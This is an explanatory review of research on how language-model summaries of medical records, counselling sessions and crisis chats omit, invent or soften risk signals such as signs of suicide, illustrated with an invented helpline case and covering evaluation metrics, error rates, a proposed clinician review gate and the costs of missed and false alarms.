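In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared all three kinds of measure with physicians' judgments. They used the records of 1,600 patients admitted to the hospital through a New York emergency department, 1,500 for training and 100 for testing. One model picked out the important sentences, and a version of Llama 2 that the team had trained further on its own examples turned them into a handoff note. Fixed rules filled in items such as laboratory results and vital signs. For 50 of the test cases, three emergency physicians then scored both the machine's note and the one a physician had written at the time.

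| Measure | Machine's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| SCALE, an entailment check for long texts | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Completeness, rated out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness, rated out of 5 | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness, rated out of 5 | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Safety, rated out of 5 | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's summaries scored higher than the physicians' on every automatic measure, but physicians rated the physician-written summaries higher on every criterion. Hartman and colleagues offer some reasons. Physicians write concisely, with shortcuts and jargon that share few words with a reference. They also add knowledge that isn't in the source notes, which an entailment check counts as unsupported. The references may also have raised the model's scores, because they were handoff notes that the team had edited and annotated,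 and the model had trained on notes edited in the same way.

The physicians rated the danger from each kind of fault on a scale from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no identified risk). Nobody gave a 1. For the machine's notes, 8.7% of the 150 ratings for incompleteness and 7.3% of those for faulty logic were a 2, meaning a potentially serious risk. The physicians' own notes received no 2s in either category. Gaps in medical knowledge accounted for three more 2s, poor selection of content and poor readability for one each, and hallucination for none. The percentages are shares of ratings, and a single note can account for three ratings.

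Faulty logic is easy to overlook because each fact can be correct. In Ruth's case, an example would be "Gave the dog away because of the move." She mentioned both but never connected them.

This result is now dated, because the model was a small version of Llama 2 that could take in only 4,096 tokens, and current models are far stronger. The three raters had also helped to prepare the training data, and the lead author works for a company, Abstractive Health. That affiliation is a reason for caution, though it hardly explains why the model's notes were rated less safe. The lesson about measurement is more relevant today than the scores. A helpline that gets only high ROUGE or entailment scores from a vendor still doesn't know whether the summaries are safe to act on.

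### A language model as judge

Developers now often use a second language model to check the summary against the source and report any problems. This method handles paraphrase, needs no reference summary and can provide an explanation for each verdict, but it is weak at detecting omissions.

To test this, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, each consisting of an intact note and the same note with a single flaw. The flaw was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Changing the wording, taking several votes and automatically tuning the prompt didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions in a single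 note.

Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text behind. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. For Ruth, the question becomes "does the summary mention that she gave the dog away?" A version with several separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact ones. A single-prompt version caught 36.9%, still missing nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. Both failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, although a reader might not need it twice.

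The team works for a company, Composo, but has released its test notes and prompts so that others can repeat the experiment. The notes came from medical consultations, some of which were invented or acted. The method may be harder to apply to a crisis chat, because much of what matters there is implied and might be left off the list of facts.

### MED-OMIT and the responder's next step

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, had already used a list of facts to find omissions, and they added a way to weight them. They reasoned that a doctor reads a patient's history in order to work out what is wrong, so a fact matters if it bears on the diagnosis. GPT-4 carries out every step of their method:

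1. It lists the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient.
2. It marks each fact that the summary leaves out, even if only in part.
3. It reads the conversation and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses.
4. It grades each fact as critical, important or other, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for leaving it out.
5. It groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis for the same underlying reason. A fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.

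The summary's score is a sum over the omitted facts:

MED-OMIT score = Σ max(importance penalty, uniqueness scores)

A higher score is worse. In one example, a tired and dizzy patient has low haemoglobin and has recently been to Vermont. Leaving out the haemoglobin adds 1 to the score, and leaving out the trip adds 0.1. But if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, the trip might be critical. The uniqueness score is meant to capture facts like this, which look trivial but are the only evidence for an unlikely diagnosis.

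Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. The figure for importance may overstate their agreement, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade first and could keep or change it. Schumacher and colleagues, at the healthcare company Curai Health, also found no significant correlation between omissions in GPT-4's summaries and either ROUGE or BERTScore, but a modest one for the weaker GPT-3.5. Word overlap may therefore have become less informative as the summaries improved.

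For a crisis responder, the next step is a more promising substitute for the diagnosis than a suicide forecast or a risk label. Forecasts of suicide are too unreliable, and clinicians dispute the value of risk labels. The next step covers whether to contact the person tonight, what to ask, and whom else to involve. Some experienced counsellors could read a full chat and decide what they would do, while others decided from a version with one fact removed. The more often removing a fact changed the decision, the more weight that fact would get.

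Ruth's headaches would probably carry almost no weight. The sister's arrival would carry more, since without it a counsellor wouldn't know when Ruth will next have company. The dog and the papers would need special treatment because either one alone still suggests preparation, so each might look dispensable until someone removed both. The move might gain weight because it is the only fact that offers an innocent explanation for the dog. It is background under weights of 5 and 1, but it could count as much as a critical fact under MED-OMIT's uniqueness rule.

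This would take counsellors many hours. A model could do this instead, as GPT-4 did in place of the doctors, but if the model treats the papers as unimportant, it may both leave them out of the summary and fail to penalise the omission.

### Error rates in recent evaluations

The figures most often quoted come from old models. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), emergency doctors checked 100 summaries by a 2023 version of GPT-4. Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 chart summaries by the original GPT-4, which could handle only a few notes at a time.

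Evaluations of later models use other methods. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on four kinds of clinical document and on biomedical articles, and used GPT-5 to label each sentence. They defined an omission as an important source sentence that the summary doesn't cover. Park and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT 5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review possible omissions from 25 hospital summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

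| Evaluation | Model | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 5 reports in 147 summaries | 46 reports in 147 summaries |
| Bedi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4–8.5% of sentences | 9.3–61% of sentences |
| Park and colleagues | Ten models | Under 1% | 45–62% of key findings |
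| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not measured | 5.6 per summary |

The rows count different things, so they don't show how fast models have improved. Some figures also need correction. Fifteen of the hallucinations Williams and colleagues found were guesses at words removed from the records for privacy, which wouldn't happen in live use. The 5.6 omissions per summary include any that at least one of the two clinicians accepted, and both accepted only 2.8. That study also looked at only the ten most likely omissions in each case, so the true number could be higher.

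Even so, omissions were more common than unsupported content in every evaluation that measured both, by a wide margin in the newer ones. GPT-4 left a concern about a Tylenol overdose out of the emergency summaries, among other facts. Omissions also seem to increase with the length of the source relative to the summary. Llama's omission rate was about 10% when the source had less than twice as many sentences as the summary, and 44% to 61% when it had roughly seven to 13 times as many. A hundred-word note on a chat that lasted for hours would be even more compressed.

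Trial summaries are an exception. Williams rated 51 of them, written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55 out of 3. Only one person did the rating, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models have stopped making unsupported claims.

People also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave the AI's summary of a simulated primary care record the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it omitted less. A helpline choosing a tool should therefore compare the tool's summaries with its counsellors' notes as well as with a perfect summary.

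Reported hallucination rates in medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Much of that spread may come from differences in how researchers count errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which write up what was said at an appointment. By a strict standard, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one failure. The team then repeated the review on a sample of the notes, changing only the instructions to the model that reviewed possible errors. The model upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a failure. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also publishes the rules for counting errors.

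All of these figures come from medical records and consultations, and only the few studies of counselling summaries are closer to Ruth's chat. The kinds of fact that summaries leave out may carry over to chats like hers better than the rates do. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported themselves. Nearly everything Ruth wrote was about her circumstances or how she felt.

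## Risk signals left out and risk signals invented

Reducing the number of danger signs a summary leaves out tends to increase the number it invents, and vice versa. A model told to report every possible sign of danger will leave out fewer, but it may also describe a woman who has found her dog a new home as preparing to die. A model told to report only what users state outright will invent fewer, but it may leave out indirect signs, such as giving away a pet, when the danger is real. A tool's omission rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also counts the signs it invents.

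An omission can also distort the rest of a summary. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a medical summary that leaves out a pending test, which makes an open question appear settled. In Ruth's case, leaving out the papers makes the dog's departure look like an ordinary result of the move.

### Stated and implied signals

Ruth explicitly mentions one sign of danger, her earlier suicide attempt. A simple program could check for it in both the chat and the summary. The dog and the papers are only indirect signs of danger, so somebody has to interpret them.

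A summary can omit Ruth's remark about the dog, repeat it ("gave away her dog") or interpret it ("shows preparatory behaviour"). If she gave the dog away simply because her new landlord doesn't allow pets, the interpretation is an invented risk signal. Repeating the remark avoids both omitting a signal and inventing one, and it leaves the judgment to the responder. But a hundred-word summary of a long chat has room for only a few such remarks, so the model still has to pick the ones that might matter.

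Implied signals are also harder to count. Two evaluators will usually agree that a summary omitted a suicide attempt, but they may disagree about whether the dog was a signal. Most available counts rely on keywords or on facts from a medical record, so they are weak evidence about remarks like Ruth's.

### Errors in the transcript

If Ruth had phoned a helpline, speech recognition software would have transcribed her words before any model summarised them. If the software missed the "not" in "I'm not going to do anything, probably", the summary could wrongly say that Ruth would probably act. A faithfulness check that compares the summary with the transcript would not catch this mistake, and only someone who listened to the recording would find it.

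*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in African-accented English, shows that transcription errors can carry over into summaries. Language models summarised human-made and machine-made transcripts of the same conversations, and another model graded the summaries. Many models did worse with the machine-made transcripts, and scores fell by 2 to 5 points on average. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, showed no significant difference. The grades cover the whole summary, so they don't show how many risk signals the models lost.

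A typed chat doesn't need speech recognition, so any error in its summary comes from the summarising model. A helpline that records calls has to check for both transcription and summarising errors, which need different fixes. The model can invent details even when the transcript is accurate, and improving the model won't restore words missing from the transcript.

### MentalCLOUDS, an early benchmark

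In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling*, Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) tested summaries of real counselling sessions. Their benchmark, MentalCLOUDS, uses transcripts of 191 sessions from public sources such as YouTube, averaging 60 utterances each. Each session has three reference summaries, one each for the client's symptoms and history, what the client revealed when the therapist invited them to talk, and the therapist's reflections.

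Adhikary and colleagues tested 11 openly available models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 39 sessions held back for testing. None of the models had more than seven billion parameters. MentalLlama, which had extra training on mental health text, had the best automatic scores overall. Five clinicians, each with more than ten years' experience, then rated summaries from the three top-scoring models. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well the summaries would work in their own clinics, Mistral averaged 0.90, MentalLlama 0.88 and MentalBART 0.76. The team concluded that none of the three was ready for clinical use.

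The clinicians saw no hallucination in roughly three quarters of the test sessions. They judged the summary "too much hallucinated" in 11% of sessions for Mistral, 8% for MentalLlama and 5% for MentalBART. Mistral, the model they liked best, had the highest rate, but the gap between it and MentalBART is only two or three sessions.

The clinicians' rating form included a score for hallucination but none for omission, so the most worrying finding appears only in the paper's discussion, without a count. The summaries left out histories of suicide risk and substance use, and at least one failed to identify a suicide risk that was present. Adhikary and colleagues call the missing items "negative histories". Clinicians often use "negative" to mean that a problem is absent, so some of the missing items may have been clients' denials, though that would not explain the missed suicide risk. A responder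 needs to know about denials too, but leaving one out is less dangerous than leaving out a threat.

The models also mixed the three kinds of content. Adhikary and colleagues object to including a therapist's interpretation in the client's history, partly because a court may treat that history as the client's own evidence. In Ruth's case, "gave away her dog" belongs in the history, but "preparing for suicide" doesn't, because it is somebody's interpretation.

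MentalCLOUDS established that a fluent counselling summary could miss suicide risk, but it gives no rate that a helpline could use today. The models it tested are now several generations old, and the sessions were publicly available American therapy, which may differ from a frightened person's late-night chat.

### Newer models

Searches found no retest of MentalCLOUDS on current models. The closest substitute is *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated clinic with artificial patients built from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. Each model interviewed the patients, ordered examinations and wrote clinical notes. The team measured how many points from the original record each note covered.

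GPT-5.5's notes covered 45% of the points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's covered 56%, the highest of any model. Eight psychiatrists and psychology experts averaged 89% on the same task, and medical trainees averaged 83%.

A fact may be missing from these notes because the model never asked about it. Summarising a finished chat is easier, so the gap between models and clinicians may be smaller there. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's interviews covered 85% of the points about the patient's main complaint but its notes covered only 55%, which suggests that it left out some of what it had learned. DeepSeek's interviews covered 42% and its notes 60%, so the difference between the two figures isn't a reliable measure of omissions. The paper gives no separate figure for suicide risk.

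The results give reason to doubt that better models have solved the problem of incomplete psychiatric notes. It is not known whether GPT-5.5 would have missed the suicide risk in the MentalCLOUDS session.

### 139 Korean counselling summaries

Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, looked for both errors in the same set of summaries. They used a public Korean collection of counselling sessions for depression, anxiety and addiction. The collection comes with a summarising model, KoAlpaca, built on a 12.8-billion-parameter Korean language model that is small and old by current standards. KoAlpaca's developers trained it on 1,278 summaries and tested it on another 139.

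One of the two researchers wrote rules to screen the 139 test summaries automatically, and the other, a clinician, reviewed them. A rule for omissions flags words about suicide, trauma or addiction that appear in the session or the reference summary but have no counterpart in the machine's summary. A rule for unsupported content flags critical clinical or risk words in the machine's summary that appear in neither the session nor the reference. Other rules check for missing sections, unusual length, diagnostic certainty ("overdiagnostic" wording), and medicalised wording such as the language of disease, treatment and patients.

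| What the rules flagged | Summaries, out of 139 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm words left out | 8 | 5.8% |
| Trauma or violence words left out | 21 | 15.1% |
| Addiction risk words left out | 19 | 13.7% |
| Whole section on risk factors missing | 4 | 2.9% |
| Section on improvement missing | 12 | 8.6% |
| Section on the counsellor's interventions missing | 19 | 13.7% |
| Possible unsupported content | 57 | 41.0% |
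| Overdiagnostic wording | 44 | 31.7% |
| Medicalised wording | 76 | 54.7% |
| Less than half the length of the reference | 34 | 24.5% |
| More than one and a half times the length of the reference | 5 | 3.6% |
| At least one flag | 127 | 91.4% |

Yang and Ha stress that all of these are rule triggers, not confirmed errors. Nobody checked by hand how often the rules were wrong. If a client says "I can't stop drinking" and the summary says "alcohol dependence", the rules may flag unsupported content, although a counsellor might accept the phrase. Just calling the client "the patient" can trigger the rule for medicalised wording.

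The rules can also miss real errors. A summary of Ruth's chat that left out the remarks about the dog and the papers would pass the keyword check because neither contains a word about suicide. Similarly, the rule for unsupported content misses an invented event if it contains no critical keyword.

Unsupported content was flagged far more often than any kind of omission, whereas most of the medical evaluations found the reverse. This doesn't show that counselling summaries contain more unsupported content than omissions, because the rules for the two errors cover different words and may differ in strictness, and the older model may have produced more unsupported content.

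The figure of 5.8% for suicide and self-harm words is a share of all 139 summaries, including those of sessions in which nobody mentioned suicide. The published table doesn't give the number of sessions in which such words came up. If they came up in 40, the model would have dropped them in 8 of 40, or 20%. A helpline needs this second rate, which measures how often a summary omits a risk that came up in the session.

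The eight flagged suicide omissions are too few to establish a difference between diagnoses. The rate was 6.5% for both depression (5 of 77 summaries) and anxiety (2 of 31), and 3.2% for addiction (1 of 31). Five of the eight omissions were in depression cases, which also made up more than half of all the summaries.

### The proposed safety gate

Yang and Ha propose a safety gate of seven checks that a summary must go through before it enters a client's record. In live use, the checks compare the summary with the original conversation. The short abstractive summary of Ruth's chat would fail three of them.

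| Check | What triggers it | Ruth's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | An unsupported or contradictory claim | Triggered by "Denies intent" |
| Self-harm or suicide | A signal left out or played down | Triggered by the missing dog and papers |
| Violence, abuse or trauma | Relevant content left out or softened | Passes |
| Addiction risk | Relapse, withdrawal, craving or similar left out or misdescribed | Passes |
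| Overdiagnosis or medicalisation | A diagnosis that no clinician has confirmed, or stigmatising certainty | Passes |
| Privacy | Names, other identifiers or raw transcript in the output | Passes |
| Completeness | A missing section or unusual length | Triggered, because nothing describes what the chatbot asked or advised |

A flag sends the summary to a clinician for review, but doesn't automatically reject it or call an ambulance. The summary remains a draft until the clinician reviews it. They can approve, edit or reject it, or ask for a further assessment. If the flag concerns suicide, violence or another serious danger, the clinician can't just dismiss it and has to write down the reason for their decision. The system records who made the decision, when, and what they did next.

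Yang and Ha illustrate the gate with an invented case close to Ruth's. A client talks indirectly about hopelessness, being unable to go on and being a burden on the family, but the summary mentions only anxiety and poor sleep. The gate flags the omission, and a clinician returns to the source, corrects the summary and follows the local crisis procedure if the danger seems immediate. This works only if the software detects indirect language, which a search for words like "suicide" would miss. A stronger language model might do better, but it might also flag clients who are just tired and miss their families.

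A gate that used the study's rules would also attach a warning to nine in ten summaries, which would hardly help a clinician decide which ones to read closely. Stricter rules would produce fewer warnings but might lose some of the eight suicide flags.

The gate is a proposal that nobody has yet tested with clinicians or clients. It also suits counselling notes, which can usually wait an hour, better than an urgent handoff. If Ruth's summary has to wait for a clinician's approval, the gate delays the call it was meant to improve. A crisis service could instead show the counsellor the flagged summary at once, beside the relevant passages of the chat. Yang and Ha recommend that counselling centres begin with offline research or closely supervised pilots, and they advise against letting a summary affect records or decisions until a person has confirmed it.

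### Suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned

The clearest account of an invented risk signal comes from British social work. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, published a report on tools that record conversations and turn them into official documents. The research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The research included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools and the rest with managers and outside experts.

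One social worker found that an AI-written record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had discussed, and deleted the passage before the record went into the council's system. Bruff described one such case, while in *Scribe and prejudice* the institute's associate director, Parker (2026), refers to "false reports of suicidal ideation" in the plural. Neither says whether the mistake began in the transcript or in the summary.

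Social workers also found less dramatic errors, such as the wrong people's names in records and gibberish where names should have been. Some documents included irrelevant details about the weather or somebody's pets when the important point was a child's distress at the parents' intense arguments. A reader in a hurry might miss the arguments even if the document mentioned them.

Telling the model to leave out pets would improve most social care records, but in Ruth's chat it would delete one of the five critical facts. A summary tool that works well in one service can be dangerous in another, even with the same instructions.

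The social workers were responsible for finding these errors. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes and then pasted the document into the council's system. Others checked it line by line, and some of them took so long that the tool saved them no time. Parker reports that checking took anywhere from a few minutes to hours. Nobody reported leaving an AI error in their own records, but some had noticed possible AI errors in their colleagues' records.

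Interviews like these can show that an error happens, but not how often. People can describe only the errors they noticed, and the interviewees didn't count how many of the records they read were correct. Estimating a rate would require comparing a random sample of records with their recordings. Bruff told the webinar that councils mostly measure the time the tools save, so their evaluations don't provide that rate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *Transcribing trust*, also describes a project to learn how councils use and evaluate the tools, not to measure their error rates.

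The social worker who deleted the false passage had been part of the conversation and knew that suicide hadn't come up. Many crisis responders lack this first-hand knowledge. A counsellor who receives only Ruth's summary has no memory of the conversation to check it against.

### Why summaries lose or add signals

Length limits are the most obvious cause of omissions, and some evidence supports this explanation. The medical evaluation by Bedi and colleagues found more omissions in summaries that were much shorter than their sources. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that longer summaries were more complete but no more faithful. Most of the errors it identified were subtle distortions or over-interpretations, which extra space does not prevent. Both results are correlations. A direct test would give one model the same chats with several word limits and count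 the risk signals that remain in each summary.

Short summaries can also understate the emotion in what someone said. *Mitigating Semantic Drift* (2025) compared summaries of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Gemini's summaries were too brief to reflect how intense the clients' emotions were. In the Korean set, a quarter of the summaries were less than half as long as their references, but Yang and Ha don't report whether those were the ones that left out suicide-related words.

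A fact's position in the conversation also seems to affect whether the summary includes it. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, and annotators marked every error. The model skipped at least one turn entirely in 29.7% of the summaries, and most of the skipped turns came from the middle of the conversation. Invented content clustered at the end of the summary, where the model often added a comment of its own.

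Ruth mentions the dog, the papers and the attempt between her everyday complaints and the more reassuring remarks at the end. A model that concentrates on the beginning and the end would report headaches and a visit, and leave out all three. It might then add a reassuring sentence of its own, such as "The user appears to have good family support."

The conversations in DIAL-SUMMER were about everyday topics and had only 4 to 20 turns, so the errors may follow a different pattern in chats that last for hours. Ramnath and colleagues also observed where errors occurred but didn't test the same remark in different positions, so their finding doesn't show that position caused the pattern. An experimenter could test this quite easily by placing Ruth's remark about the dog at the start, middle or end of otherwise identical chats.

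Templates may lead models to omit fewer risk signals but invent more, though none of these studies tests that. A heading such as "Suicide risk" prompts the model to look for signs of it, but the model is also likely to write something under the heading even if the subject never came up. Social care tools often produce documents in a fixed official format, so the template is one possible explanation for the suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned.

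The Korean summaries suggest that a template can keep a heading in place even when details that belong under it are lost. Only four of the 139 lacked the section on risk factors, but more had lost specific words about suicide, trauma or addiction. The developers had also excluded sessions with healthy people from the summary training data where there were no symptoms or risks to describe. The model was therefore trained on few or no summaries with nothing to report under "risk", and it may have learned to always report something. Testing both ideas would require comparing summaries produced with and without a template, or with different training data.

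Indirect language is the least tested of the four. The nearest evidence is about chatbots' replies to users. According to *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), replies were more likely to leave out something important when the user told a long story or expressed great distress. The omissions were concentrated in prompts about crisis and suicidal thoughts. People in crisis often write this way, but answering a message is a different task from summarising it, and the study doesn't isolate indirect wording.

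There is still a plausible reason to expect summaries to omit or invent risk signals. A model can copy "headaches" and "poor sleep" because clinical notes already use such terms. Ruth's remark about her papers has no standard clinical label until someone connects it with the dog and the earlier attempt. A model may leave the remark out if it treats each one separately, but looking for connections may lead it to report some that aren't there.

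### The cost of each error

If a summary leaves out a real danger, a counsellor may put the case at the bottom of the queue, and the person may die. An invented danger may lead the counsellor to spend an hour on someone who didn't need it while another caller waits. Most people would accept several false alarms to avoid one missed danger, though how many depends on what happens after an alarm.

Suppose a model finds a possible risk signal and estimates a probability *p* that it is genuine. Let *M* be the cost of leaving out a genuine signal and *F* the cost of reporting a false one. The expected cost of leaving the signal out is *pM*, and the expected cost of reporting it is (1 − *p*)*F*. Reporting is the better choice when:

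p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should report any danger with a probability above 1/21, or about 5%. That ratio might be reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a friendly call from a counsellor. If a false alarm sends police to someone's home, it might be half as bad as a missed danger, which would raise the threshold to a third. The same sentence about Ruth could belong in a summary for a counsellor but not in one for an emergency dispatcher.

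A low threshold also has an effect on everyone else's summaries. Consider two rules for 1,000 invented chats, 50 of which contain a genuine danger:

| Rule | Genuine dangers missed | False dangers reported | Share of reports that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only strong signs | 20 | 10 | 75% |
| Report any possible sign | 3 | 150 | 24% |

The broader rule catches 17 more dangers but adds 140 false alarms, so it is better only if missing a danger is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. Even then, three quarters of its warnings are wrong. Counsellors may start to ignore them, which Yang and Ha call alert fatigue, and would then miss some of the 17 extra dangers.

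The worst result of a false alarm is an emergency response that the person neither needs nor wants. Officers might arrive at Ruth's home at midnight, or an ambulance might take her to hospital against her wishes. She could lose a day's work, feel humiliated and decide never to mention such things to a chatbot again, so the next summary might miss a real danger. None of these studies measures how often a mistaken summary leads to an emergency response, so nobody can yet estimate *F* reliably.

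An accurate summary can also lead to unwanted intervention, since most people with real risk signals don't go on to die by suicide. A helpline should therefore decide separately what a summary reports and what justifies an emergency visit. If any mention of danger triggers a visit, staff and developers have a reason to leave such mentions out of summaries.

False signals can also do harm long after the conversation. In social care, a mistaken report of suicidal thoughts could affect a decision about someone's children. Parker warns of faulty evidence in court proceedings, and BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions. Fear of blame could encourage careful checking, but it could also lead workers to leave every possible danger in the record, including false ones.

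A responder who can speak to the person may discover that a signal in the summary was invented. If the counsellor says, "I understand you've been thinking about suicide," Ruth can object that she never said so, though the counsellor may not believe her, because people sometimes hide such thoughts. If the summary omits a signal, the counsellor has no reason to raise the subject.

A false alarm does much less harm when the summary includes the remark that prompted the warning. A counsellor who reads "has given the dog away" can ask who is looking after the dog now, and the question does no harm if the dog went to a friend with a garden.

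## The person's own words and tone

A model that reports Ruth's remark about the dog must also choose between her words and its own. The invented chat gives one of her lines in full, "I'm not going to do anything, probably". A model can quote that line, paraphrase it closely, translate it into clinical language, or soften it by making it milder or vaguer.

| Treatment | What the summary would contain | What a responder could no longer infer |
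|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Asked whether she was safe, Ruth wrote: "I'm not going to do anything, probably" | Very little, except perhaps how long she took to answer |
| Close paraphrase | Ruth said she probably wouldn't do anything | That she gave the assurance first and then weakened it |
| Clinical translation | Denies suicidal intent | That she sounded unsure, that nobody had asked about suicide, and that she never used the word |
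| Softening | Ruth offered some reassurance about her safety | What the reassurance was, and how weak |

The paraphrase keeps "probably" but moves it. Ruth may have added the word because she couldn't quite give the assurance, or it may just be how she talks. A counsellor who has the original line can ask her about it, but from the paraphrase alone couldn't be sure the word was hers.

Some clinicians see advantages in clinical translation. For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried an AI scribe with trained people playing the patients. One psychiatrist had asked a patient about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased to be able to speak plainly with the patient and still get a note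 in the terms colleagues use. But Bokhari and colleagues warn that the phrase may imply a more explicit assessment than took place. Similarly, "denies suicidal intent" would lead a counsellor to think that somebody had asked Ruth about suicide.

People who write records by hand also replace a patient's account with their own. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of emergency department assessments, describes a patient whose suicide attempt was described as "impulsive" when her case was discussed, although she disagreed. The researchers warn that such changes are likely to go uncontested once in the file, and that later staff may miss a danger that has been played down.

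A model may also name an emotion instead of reporting the words that showed it. In one session in *Mitigating Semantic Drift*, a client with a sore throat fears losing a job, and the clinician calls this "grand staging". The client replies that they are about to say something they don't want to say, and leaves. In ChatGPT's summary, the client leaves "frustrated and misunderstood". That is a fair guess, but it omits the client's effort to hold back. The summary directly quotes only the clinician, perhaps because the researchers had asked for a summary organised around the quality of the counselling.

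### Accurate sentences, different impression

A summary can pass a faithfulness check and still leave the wrong impression through its wording. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from news. A human-written summary reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described "a growing scandal", which adds a judgment even though both summaries can fit the facts.

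One study examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. The researchers used votes from three language models to label whether each summary promoted an interpretation, then corrected the rates using expert labels for 320 summaries. Large models such as GPT-4 often did this more than human writers, whose rate ranged from 31% in health and science to about 53% in politics. News writers are rewarded for a strong angle, so the rates may not apply to a note for a counsellor. The labels also don't show whether a summary made events sound better or worse.

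Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured the direction. A model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the team calculated:

framing change = summaries whose label differs from the source's label / all summaries

The average across models was 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for 1,000 news interviews and four small or older models. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral one negative. Complete reversals were rare. These are shares of all summaries, so the rate of negative-to-neutral changes among negative interviews must be higher. That change is the one to worry about in a chat like Ruth's, because the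 counsellor would get a calm note about someone in distress.

In *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the same UC San Diego team tested whether a change in tone affects decisions. Seventy people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries would have bought the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the original reviews. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes in tone, so an ordinary summary would probably have a smaller effect. Choosing a headset is also very different from deciding whether to call someone in distress that night. The team tried 18 ways to reduce these and other distortions, and none worked for every model and task.

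A study of 905 hotels on TripAdvisor suggests a more worrying pattern. Quan and Shen's *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries were more positive than the reviews, especially for hotels with low ratings. In *Information Disclosure and AI*, Holtz discussed the study and asked whether the result would hold under other measures of sentiment. Helplines also lack a travel site's reasons to favor cheerful summaries. But a helpline could check for the same pattern by comparing how well summaries keep the tone of its gravest and mildest chats.

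One label for a whole conversation can't show whether the person's mood was improving or getting worse. Xiang, Neerincx and Tan (2026), in *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition*, compared the sequence of emotions in a dialogue with the sequence in its summary. One of their measures counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other:

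similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sequence)

Suppose Ruth's chat goes from frustration to sadness to neutral, but the summary goes straight from frustration to neutral. It leaves out the sadness, which is the part of the chat with the dog and the papers. Restoring that step takes one edit, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

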